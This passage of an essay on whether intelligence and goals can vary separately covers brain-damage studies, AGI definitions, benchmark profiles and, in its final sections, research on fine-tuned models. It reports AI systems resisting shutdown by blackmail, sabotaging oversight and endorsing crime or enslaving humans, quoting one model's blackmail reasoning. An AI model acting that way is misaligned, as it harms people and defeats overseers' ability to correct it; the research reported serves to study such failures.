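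Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may choose the bad decks simply because they have trouble abandoning a choice that has been working. The bad decks look good at first. One of them pays out $100 nine times in a row before a card that costs $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. This seriously weakens the idea that the patients cannot take the future into account.

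In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. That is a fair point about the students, but it does not address the result with the rearranged cards.

The evidence from sweating is modest. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between skin reactions before a choice and success at the task. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in success. In eight studies that compared reactions to good and bad decks, the effect was only 0.10, and Simonovic and colleagues suspect that researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no effect. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, concludes that the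 task involves brain networks for emotion and reward as well as for planning and control, and that some findings remain inconsistent.

Emotion therefore probably contributes to decisions like these, but we don't know how much. E.V.R.'s case complicates both sides' arguments. His general reasoning survived damage that ruined his judgement, which is a kind of separation. But he could not manage his own affairs, which counts against expecting a mind with less emotion to plan coolly and efficiently.

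### Sentences about handing over a pen

Mitchell's case for embodied cognition also includes evidence that we understand language partly with the systems we use for perceiving and moving. A famous example is the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. People hear or read a sentence and move a hand to show that it makes sense. They are supposedly faster if the movement matches the sentence, such as pulling the hand towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". In one of the original experiments, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds on responses of about 1.8 seconds, or nearly 9 per cent.

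Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tried to reproduce the effect in 18 laboratories. They published their plan in advance, including a rule that an effect below 2.5 per cent would be too small to matter. After exclusions they had data from 1,278 people, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. For native English speakers, the effect was probably between about minus 0.6 and plus 0.4 per cent. Kaschak and another member of the team, Arthur Glenberg, had reported the original effect in 2002, so hostility to the finding is unlikely to explain the result.

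Defenders of embodied language still defend the effect. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, argues that the procedure was complicated and that the average of nearly zero may hide a positive effect in some people and a negative one in others. Morey and colleagues warn against treating their result as a decisive refutation of embodied language, because brain scans and other kinds of experiment suggest that the motor system is active when we understand language.

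Even a reliable effect would not have shown that understanding needs a body. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that people might be reacting to the last few words, such as "to you", rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. And if the motor system becomes active whenever we understand a sentence about handing over a pen, we might still understand the sentence without that activity. Similarly, many people move their lips when they read a difficult passage, but few would stop understanding it if they had to keep their mouths still.

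### What a double dissociation shows

E.V.R. did well on tests of reasoning and badly at gambling. Neuropsychologists call this a *dissociation*. On its own, it is weak evidence that two abilities are separable, because one task may be harder than the other. A poor swimmer might manage a width of the pool but not a length, and we wouldn't conclude that widths and lengths need different abilities. A *double dissociation*, in which one person can do A but not B and another can do B but not A, is better evidence because a difference in difficulty can't explain it.

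Language and reasoning are a good example of capacities that can be separated. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the cognitive scientists Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that complex thought does not require it. They point to people with severe *aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage, some of whom can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what somebody else believes. Other people speak fluently but have great difficulty reasoning. In healthy people, the brain areas that respond strongly to language respond very little to tasks such as arithmetic.

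This counts somewhat against Good's suggestion that language may be essential to scientific imagination, although solving a logic problem is very different from having a new scientific idea.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* found a less clear separation between language and reasoning. The study looked for patients who could no longer understand language but could still reason. About 70 per cent of patients completed at least two of the six stages of a card-sorting test, but none of those with severe comprehension problems did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. This supports separating grammar from reasoning, but leaves it less clear whether reasoning can survive the loss of word meanings. Reasoning might depend on those meanings, or a large stroke may have damaged two systems that sit close together in the brain.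 One patient with severe comprehension problems scored 70 per cent on a picture-ordering test, so poor comprehension doesn't always come with poor reasoning.

People with *savant* abilities also have very uneven minds. Some can name the day of the week for any date, or play a long piece of music after hearing it once, but need help with everyday life. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could read and translate more than a dozen languages but did poorly on non-verbal tests and could not live independently. His mind developed this way, so his skill with languages can't be left over from a time when his other abilities were normal. But savant skills are mostly narrow, and the paperclip machine needs a very wide range of skills.

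Opposite patterns can also have a single cause. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to invest $1 of it. Each time, a coin toss decided whether an investor lost the dollar or received $2.50. An investment returned $1.25 on average, so investing every time had the highest expected return. Fifteen of the players had damage to brain regions involved in emotion, and seven had damage to other regions.

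| | Rounds in which they invested | After losing the previous round | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related regions | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |
| No damage | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |

The patients with damage to emotion-related regions had done badly at the Iowa gambling task, and those with damage elsewhere had done well. In the investment game the ranking was the other way round. This looks like evidence for two abilities, one for gambling with cards and another for investing. But a single difference might explain both results, if the patients with emotional damage are less put off by losses. That would hurt them when they should abandon a bad deck and help them when they should keep investing. (Shiv and colleagues also mention that the odds are known in one game and unknown in the other, which might matter.)

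A double dissociation shows that people can do one task without the other, but we need further evidence to tell which parts of the mind are responsible. Results from new patients can also contradict an apparent dissociation. Bechara and colleagues had argued that decision-making in the gambling task and *working memory*, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, depend on different brain areas and can fail separately. Maia and McClelland point to later studies in which patients with damage to the area for working memory also did badly at the gambling task.

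Other research on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is more relevant to the question of goals. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared 25 patients with damage there with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest or make a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or for somebody else. Patients with damage to this region were less willing to work for another person and used less force when they did. However, damage towards the side of the region made people more generous than patients with damage elsewhere.

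*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* studied 28 patients who matched the comparison groups on a short test of thinking and attention. They reported about as much empathy as those groups but had trouble learning which choices would benefit another person. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, five patients with damage in the same region were less inclined than other patients to stick with a goal they had started on. How much someone cares about others and how firmly they stick to a goal can therefore change without a general collapse of intelligence. This is some evidence of separability, so Mitchell's "nothing" is too strong. But none of these patients was purely rational, and as far as anyone knows, no one ever has been.

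### From people to other minds

Even if Mitchell is right that human reasoning, emotions and common sense are thoroughly entangled, it doesn't follow that they must be entangled in every mind. All humans belong to one species with a single evolutionary history, so we can't determine by studying more humans whether a feature we all share is a requirement of intelligence or an accident of our ancestry.

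In the mutual-support model, van der Maas and colleagues let each ability's limit, K, differ from person to person but treat M, the amount of help between abilities, as the same for everybody. If M is set to zero, the equation still has a solution, in which each ability stops at its own limit. So even if the model is exactly right about people, it describes how human abilities happen to develop and gives no reason to expect the same values of M in a machine.

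*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that human reasoning may be bound up with emotions and biases but denies that an artificial mind must work the same way. Its example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays some Atari games better than any human without feeling pleasure at reaching a checkpoint. Mitchell could reply that a game is narrow and that her claim is about intelligence as broad as ours. The review anticipates this reply and argues that machines trained on human data pick up human biases anyway, so even if broad intelligence requires biases, that would hardly hold them back. This is a good answer to the claim that such machines would be difficult to build, but it makes a machine with no trace of human values seem slightly less likely.

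Mitchell's reason for wanting machines to have humanlike common sense is that they will need it to work with us in our world. This seems right, but it is a point about usefulness, and it leaves open whether "common sense" includes caring about people as well as understanding them. Mitchell's argument works only if common sense includes caring, and the evidence from psychology doesn't establish that it must.

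In a comment on Mitchell's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found it plausible that advanced AIs will have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But he pointed out that sociopaths have all of these, and we would not want them to have superhuman intelligence. So even if intelligence cannot be separated from these traits, an AI that has them may not be safe. A machine with our fear of death and resentment of rivals might be more dangerous than one with neither.

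Most of the patients with brain damage grew up with normal brains and lost something later, which weakens the argument from their cases to machines. People may need emotions to learn what matters, even if they can manage without some of them afterwards. Cases of very early damage help to test this possibility, but few are known. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities and severely impaired social behaviour, which suggests that ordinary intelligence can develop without ordinary social feeling. But the study covered only two people, and both still had the rest of a human brain and presumably a human upbringing.

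The paperclip machine also lacks far more than any of these patients. A mind that keeps working after losing one capacity might not keep working after losing most of them. Patients who care less about other people still get hungry, bored and lonely, and any of these might help to keep a mind working. No injury has ever given someone a superhuman ability to plan, either. A single patient can refute a general claim, and E.V.R. refutes the claim that anybody who reasons well on paper will make sensible decisions. But he could not run his own life, so his case is weak evidence that the paperclip machine could run a planet full of factories.

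## Human-level definitions and machines with uneven abilities

Psychologists learnt which human abilities correlate by giving many people the same tests. Since 2023, AI researchers have adapted such tests for machines, partly to find out how close machines are to "human level". To score this, somebody has to decide which abilities count, how good a machine must be at them, and how to combine the results.

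### From levels to percentages

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Breadth is whether the system performs at that level on one kind of task or on many, so Deep Blue, which only played chess, counts as narrow.

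*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time "Emerging AGI" and found that no deployed system had reached "Competent AGI". Those models could already write short essays and simple code competently, but mathematics was one of their weaker subjects. Three years later, mathematics is one of language models' strongest subjects, which nobody could have predicted from the label "emerging" alone.

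In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced levels with a percentage. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. This theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list therefore reflects how skills vary together among humans.

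Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. The questions are often easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
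| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
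| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Full marks mean only that a system can do what educated adults can do. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics. But on a set of research-level problems, GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power, managed 13 per cent, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported as a record. (Newer models have since left both far behind.)

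The zero for storing memories is stranger, because GPT-5 knew a great deal, and a person who had never been able to store anything would know almost nothing. A language model can know a lot without storing new memories because it gets its knowledge during training, which then stops. It can use what you tell it within a conversation, but it won't have that information in the next one unless its makers add some form of memory. The nearest human cases are people with severe amnesia, who may keep much of what they learnt before they became ill. A reader of the philosophy news site Daily Nous compared the models' inability to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder.

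This unfamiliar combination has a known example and a known mechanism. The way engineers build and train the model explains the combination. The list of ten abilities showed only that one score was high and another was zero.

### Choices inside the score

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally because they want to reward breadth, but other weights would be just as easy to apply. GPT-5 would score 67 per cent if mathematics were worth 20 points and memory storage nothing, and the same model would score 47 per cent if those two weights were swapped.

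In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that people who define AGI make many choices like this and tend to present them as technical, although they are partly value judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They also leave out specialised know-how that people are paid for. Each decision has a reason, but somebody who thought intelligence showed itself mainly in looking after children or repairing engines would have drawn up a different list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think more people should have a say in these decisions.

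The reasoning section includes planning and working out what other people believe, but nothing on the list covers examining one's own goals. Fodor, and Müller and Cannon, count that as part of the human range of abilities, and their case against the paperclip machine depends on it. Under this definition, a machine could score 100 per cent without ever evaluating whether paperclips were worth making. That doesn't show that such a machine is possible, because whoever writes the list can decide, without any evidence about minds, whether general intelligence includes reflection on goals.

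The tests may also measure something different when a machine takes them. An optician's chart, for example, measures eyesight only if the patient has not memorised the letters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from people cannot establish whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned that a system might solve broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks, so they chose tests of separate, narrow abilities. This probably helps, but a machine could also find an unexpected way of passing a narrow test.

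### The dispute over the *Nature* article

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence. They started from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In her account of the article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes holding an adequate conversation. The next requires things like gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair, since we don't demand it of one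 another. (Nine months later came the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.)

The philosopher Edward Feser objects in his blog post *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that this definition is circular. In one common usage, a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, so the definition explains intelligence in terms of itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the same complaint about the phrase "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" unexplained.

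The charge is fair against the informal wording, but that wording is easy to fix. Chen and colleagues go on to name the domains they mean, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues name theirs in much more detail. Testing whether a system can do calculus doesn't require a theory of what makes calculus cognitive.

This change to the definition doesn't answer Feser's other two objections. The first is that the definition is too broad, because it can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. Similarly, a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal couldn't use that definition to show that he had found gold rather than pyrite. The second is that mathematics and language follow from intelligence but are not what it consists of. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its composition, but heavy water has the same properties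 and a different composition.

That is very close to the complaint that a list of abilities explains nothing. Feser proposes instead that intelligence consists of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This improves on a list by connecting the capacities, but it doesn't specify what connects them or whether something with all three could care only about paperclips. Feser adds that computers merely simulate intelligence, as stage magicians simulate magic. One of his readers asked whether there was anything in particular that computers would therefore never be able to do. Unless there is, the argument gives us no reason to feel safe from a machine that simulates planning well enough to carry out its plans.

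### What the *Nature* argument removes

Chen and colleagues start with humans and remove traits. According to Johnson, they try to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution. This is recombination, and for each trait they remove, they need a reason to think that the remaining traits can work without it.

To argue that general intelligence doesn't depend on movement, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. In the passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that motor capabilities are "separable from general intelligence". Hawking shows that a great physicist can keep working with very little movement. But he fell ill at about 21, after a childhood in which he had walked, climbed and handled things,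 so his case has the same limitation as those of most patients with brain damage. Language models are better evidence because they never had bodies, although they learned from text written by people who did.

Chen and colleagues illustrate intelligence without autonomy with the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering every question correctly but speaking only when asked. Imagining such an oracle doesn't show that it is possible, just as imagining transparent iron doesn't show that iron could be transparent. Here too, AI models are a more useful example than the thought experiment, since they answer hard questions without setting themselves goals.

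Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for saying it requires a body. If the standard is human, requiring something that humans have is not obviously biased. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but their argument would then depend heavily on the meaning of "cognitive", which was Feser's point.

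They also set aside learning speed, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a year. Chollet would say that the one who took a year is the more intelligent learner. Both views may be right, because Chollet is describing how someone acquires a skill rather than the skill itself.

### Same answers, different methods

Several critics objected that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, said that when a person gives a good answer, we rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. Similarly, we can usually recognise fruit at a glance in a grocer's shop, but if we learnt that a nearby factory made convincing wax apples, it would be sensible, not prejudiced, to look more closely.

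Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, offer some evidence that people and language models use different methods. In one comparison, both rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same final rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the material was explicitly uncertain. This difference wasn't visible from the ratings alone. The comparison is a good example of two architectures producing the same capability, although it doesn't follow that only the human one is intelligent.

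Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further. People designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains the models' behaviour well enough that we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. We attribute intelligence to humans because we have no such explanation of their behaviour. But this would make intelligence depend on our ignorance. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action, Vannacci's reasoning would seem to imply that people had never been intelligent. Knowing the training principle is also different from knowing how a trained model gets its answers. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

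The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) instead criticizes the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and it makes the overall verdict less interesting than how an AI's scores vary across those abilities.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

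*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes a way to describe such patterns without ranking them. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles human intelligence, and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far.

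An intelligence can be familiar because it acts as we do or because it uses the same mechanisms. The models that rated news sources were more familiar in their behavior than in their mechanisms. The Turing test checks only for familiar behavior, and only in conversation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that hardly any human would make. Their example is an image-recognition program that may identify thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Researchers can cause such errors on purpose by altering an image so slightly that people see no difference. In 2019, a team led by Andrew Ilyas found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are really in the images but that people cannot see. This counts against critics who take the errors to show that the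 programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody thinks this proves that humans are unintelligent.

So we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from whether it passes or fails a single test. Legg and Hutter, for example, described a program that did well on IQ tests but at little else.

A bad score can also mislead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who altered some standard puzzles about what other people believe, found that language models then got them wrong, and concluded that the models had no ability to reason about beliefs. This would follow only if the ability were all or nothing, but people have it in different degrees, and some would also get the altered puzzles wrong.

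Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence can be measured on one scale in a non-arbitrary way, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. GPT-5's scores of 47, 57 and 67 per cent are a small example. Some comparisons are still not arbitrary. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights, unless they all fall on abilities where the two models tied. The weights can change which system ranks higher only when one is better at some things and worse at others.

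### GPT-6 Astra's profile

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has an uneven *capability profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks. In September 2026 it scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. It scored about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work.

According to the QbitAI reporter henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, most of the people who wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did a short research project, typically over some weeks, and condensed the result into one problem whose answer a computer can check. The problems cover number theory, topology, algebraic geometry and other fields. An audit in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. When the test came out in July 2025, the best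 score was about 5 per cent.

The test checks only answers, so a model can sometimes solve a problem with a numerical shortcut instead of the mathematics the problem's author intended. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for such shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. On that problem, at least, the model's method as well as its answer was fairly similar to a human's.

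In *Remote Labor Index*, by contrast, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents, systems that can use software and take many steps on their own, real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The figure for Astra comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives 41.3 per cent for Anthropic's own Fable 5.2.

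The two percentages are on different scales, so they don't mean that Astra is nearly five times as good at mathematics as at freelance work. Both tests also compare the machine with many specialists. No single freelancer could do all the projects, and few mathematicians could solve problems so far outside their own fields. Uneven abilities are also common in people; a mathematician may be unable to animate a video, for example.

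Astra's mix of abilities is still unfamiliar. Its training gave it far more text about architecture, games and animation than any mathematician has read. We would expect a person who had read that much, and who could solve research problems across most of mathematics, to produce acceptable work on more than about one project in five. People who are very good at one kind of difficult mental work can usually learn others, but that pattern would have been a poor basis for predicting what Astra can do. Someone who argued in 2020 that a machine would need a human professional's all-round competence before it could do research-level mathematics would have been wrong, even if the argument fitted the evidence from people.

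The gap may not last. Fable 5.2's score is already almost double Astra's, and later models may do both kinds of work equally well. But the combination has existed, so it is possible. No one has support this strong for the paperclip machine, and Astra's scores don't add any, because neither test measures a system's goals.

Some of the unevenness may also come from the set-up. An October 2026 article in EconoTimes reports that on another test, a successor to Chollet's corpus of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test and 99.9 per cent with a different connection. A profile therefore describes a model together with its tools. Better tools might raise the freelance score without any change to the model.

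Astra's scores also vary widely within a single subject. Henry reports that it solved only 2 of 68 problems, about 3 per cent, in a related test of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which required complete proofs that a computer could check. It scored 97.6 per cent elsewhere in the same subject. This difference is unsurprising, because no human had solved those problems. A low score suggests an unfamiliar weakness only if people who share the machine's strengths would have done better.

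The leading models also differ from one another in what they do best. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and its analyst Jaeho Lee breaks the results down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. Which model is "more intelligent" therefore depends on whether the task is mathematics or software engineering.

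### Do abilities go together in machines?

Correlations among machines' test scores might be a better guide to machines than human correlations are. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as if they were people taking a set of intelligence tests. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Eight of the benchmarks had enough data to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, so machines show a positive manifold as humans do.

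The general factor looks even stronger in AI models than in people. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, and about 66 per cent in an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. In people the figure is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

This seems to count against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, since a model that did well on one of these benchmarks probably did well on the others. But part of the reason is that developers set out to improve their models, so newer ones are better at everything than older ones. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age. Krakauer also points out that many models learn from much the same text, and that companies train models with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Any of these factors could produce correlations between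 abilities that don't depend on each other.

When he compared models from the same period, the single factor became less dominant. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained four models, far too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that abilities became less correlated once companies stopped improving models mainly by making them bigger.

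The benchmarks are also mostly short written tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so we can't use correlations among them to predict how well a model would do a freelance animation job. And, as with people, a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that either needs the other. To find that out, researchers would have to change one ability and see what happened to the others.

### Distinctions that people may lack

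All the definitions and profiles so far use abilities that people have names for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether a language model might also use distinctions that humans have no adequate concept for. They call the internal states that carry such distinctions *xeno-representations*.

A mild version of this happens between human languages. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English speakers can just say "blue". But an English speaker can easily learn the difference. Pierucci and colleagues mean distinctions that we could not adequately express even after studying them.

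A machine could have familiar abilities and a familiar goal and still sort things into categories that we couldn't follow. This would be a different kind of strangeness from Astra's, because we understand what it is to be good at topology and bad at animation, just as we understand what it would be to want only paperclips.

Researchers could detect a xeno-representation without understanding it. They could find a pattern of activity inside a model, record when it occurs, strengthen or suppress it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. If the effects were reliable, they would know that the pattern affected behaviour, even if they didn't know what it represented. Similarly, doctors sometimes know that a drug works, at what dose and for whom, long before they know why.

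Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions. This is true but shows very little, because the same holds for an idealised thermometer that can take any value between 0 and 100 degrees. There are more ways to divide those values into two groups than there are sentences to describe them. As with Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, a huge number of candidates is no evidence that any particular one is real. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and leave the question of whether trained models use any such distinctions to be settled by experiment.

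If machines can draw distinctions that no person has ever drawn, we can't fully describe them by recombining human traits. Lewis conceded that rearranging the contents of known worlds never yields an alien property. Someone who imagines an AI by editing a description of a person can remove the person's sympathy or multiply their memory, but can't add a distinction that no person has drawn. People who monitor AI systems for deception, manipulation and other dangers that already have names face the same limit. The limit is easy to miss in the paperclip story because the machine is rather familiar, with a single goal that we already have a word for.

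## Which traits vary separately in trained language models

Krakauer compared language models as he found them, but other researchers have deliberately changed a model's character. They *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples, and then check what else about it has changed. Unlike Astra's test scores, these results have some bearing on goals.

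### From bad car advice to bank robbery

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming, including some in favour of enslaving humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

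Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it also occurs with training data other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one of these sets at a time and asked each version 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Versions trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

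The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. They gave it no wrong answers to copy, only a score that was higher when its own answer was wrong. So the effect does not depend on copying wrong answers written by a language model, which might have carried a general nastiness along with the bad advice. A score contains very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training made use of something already in the model.

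The traits do not always occur together. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 from models trained on good advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models trained on medical, financial and sports data. So even for these models, graders did not count most answers as misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied across questions.

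Some kinds of bad training have narrower effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### The toxic persona

To find out why fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can lead it to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened each one in the original model to see its effect. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

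This offers a mechanism for why these traits appear together. Insecure code and advice to rob a bank have little in common, but the same unpleasant character might produce both. If training on insecure code makes that character more prominent, the model also shows more of the character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

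There may be several such characters. Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest features in one model each produced a different kind of misalignment: dreams of being worshipped by the whole world, strict moral rules about gender, and speeches to rouse the masses. In another model, turning up a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their fine-tuning had produced. Turning up randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

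These results suggest that some character traits are tied to one another, but not that good character is tied to ability. Vetter and colleagues counted only settings at which at most a tenth of the answers were incoherent, so the model still spoke fluently while its character changed. The change is also easy to undo. After GPT-4o had learnt to write insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress its misalignment completely, far fewer than it takes to make a model knowledgeable.

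An engineer may not be able to change a model's final goal as easily as the advice it gives. A model can recommend robbing a bank without planning to rob one, and writing fluently requires much less ability than running a vast paperclip-making operation.

### Giving advice and taking it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to improve a model's character, and tested models on fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

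Models that chose blackmail often wrote out their reasons. In one example, the model observed that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then went ahead because a shutdown would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. This looks rather like an amoralist's reasoning, and like the reasoning that Häggström expects from a paperclip machine. (What a model writes may not be what actually produces its choice.)

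Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
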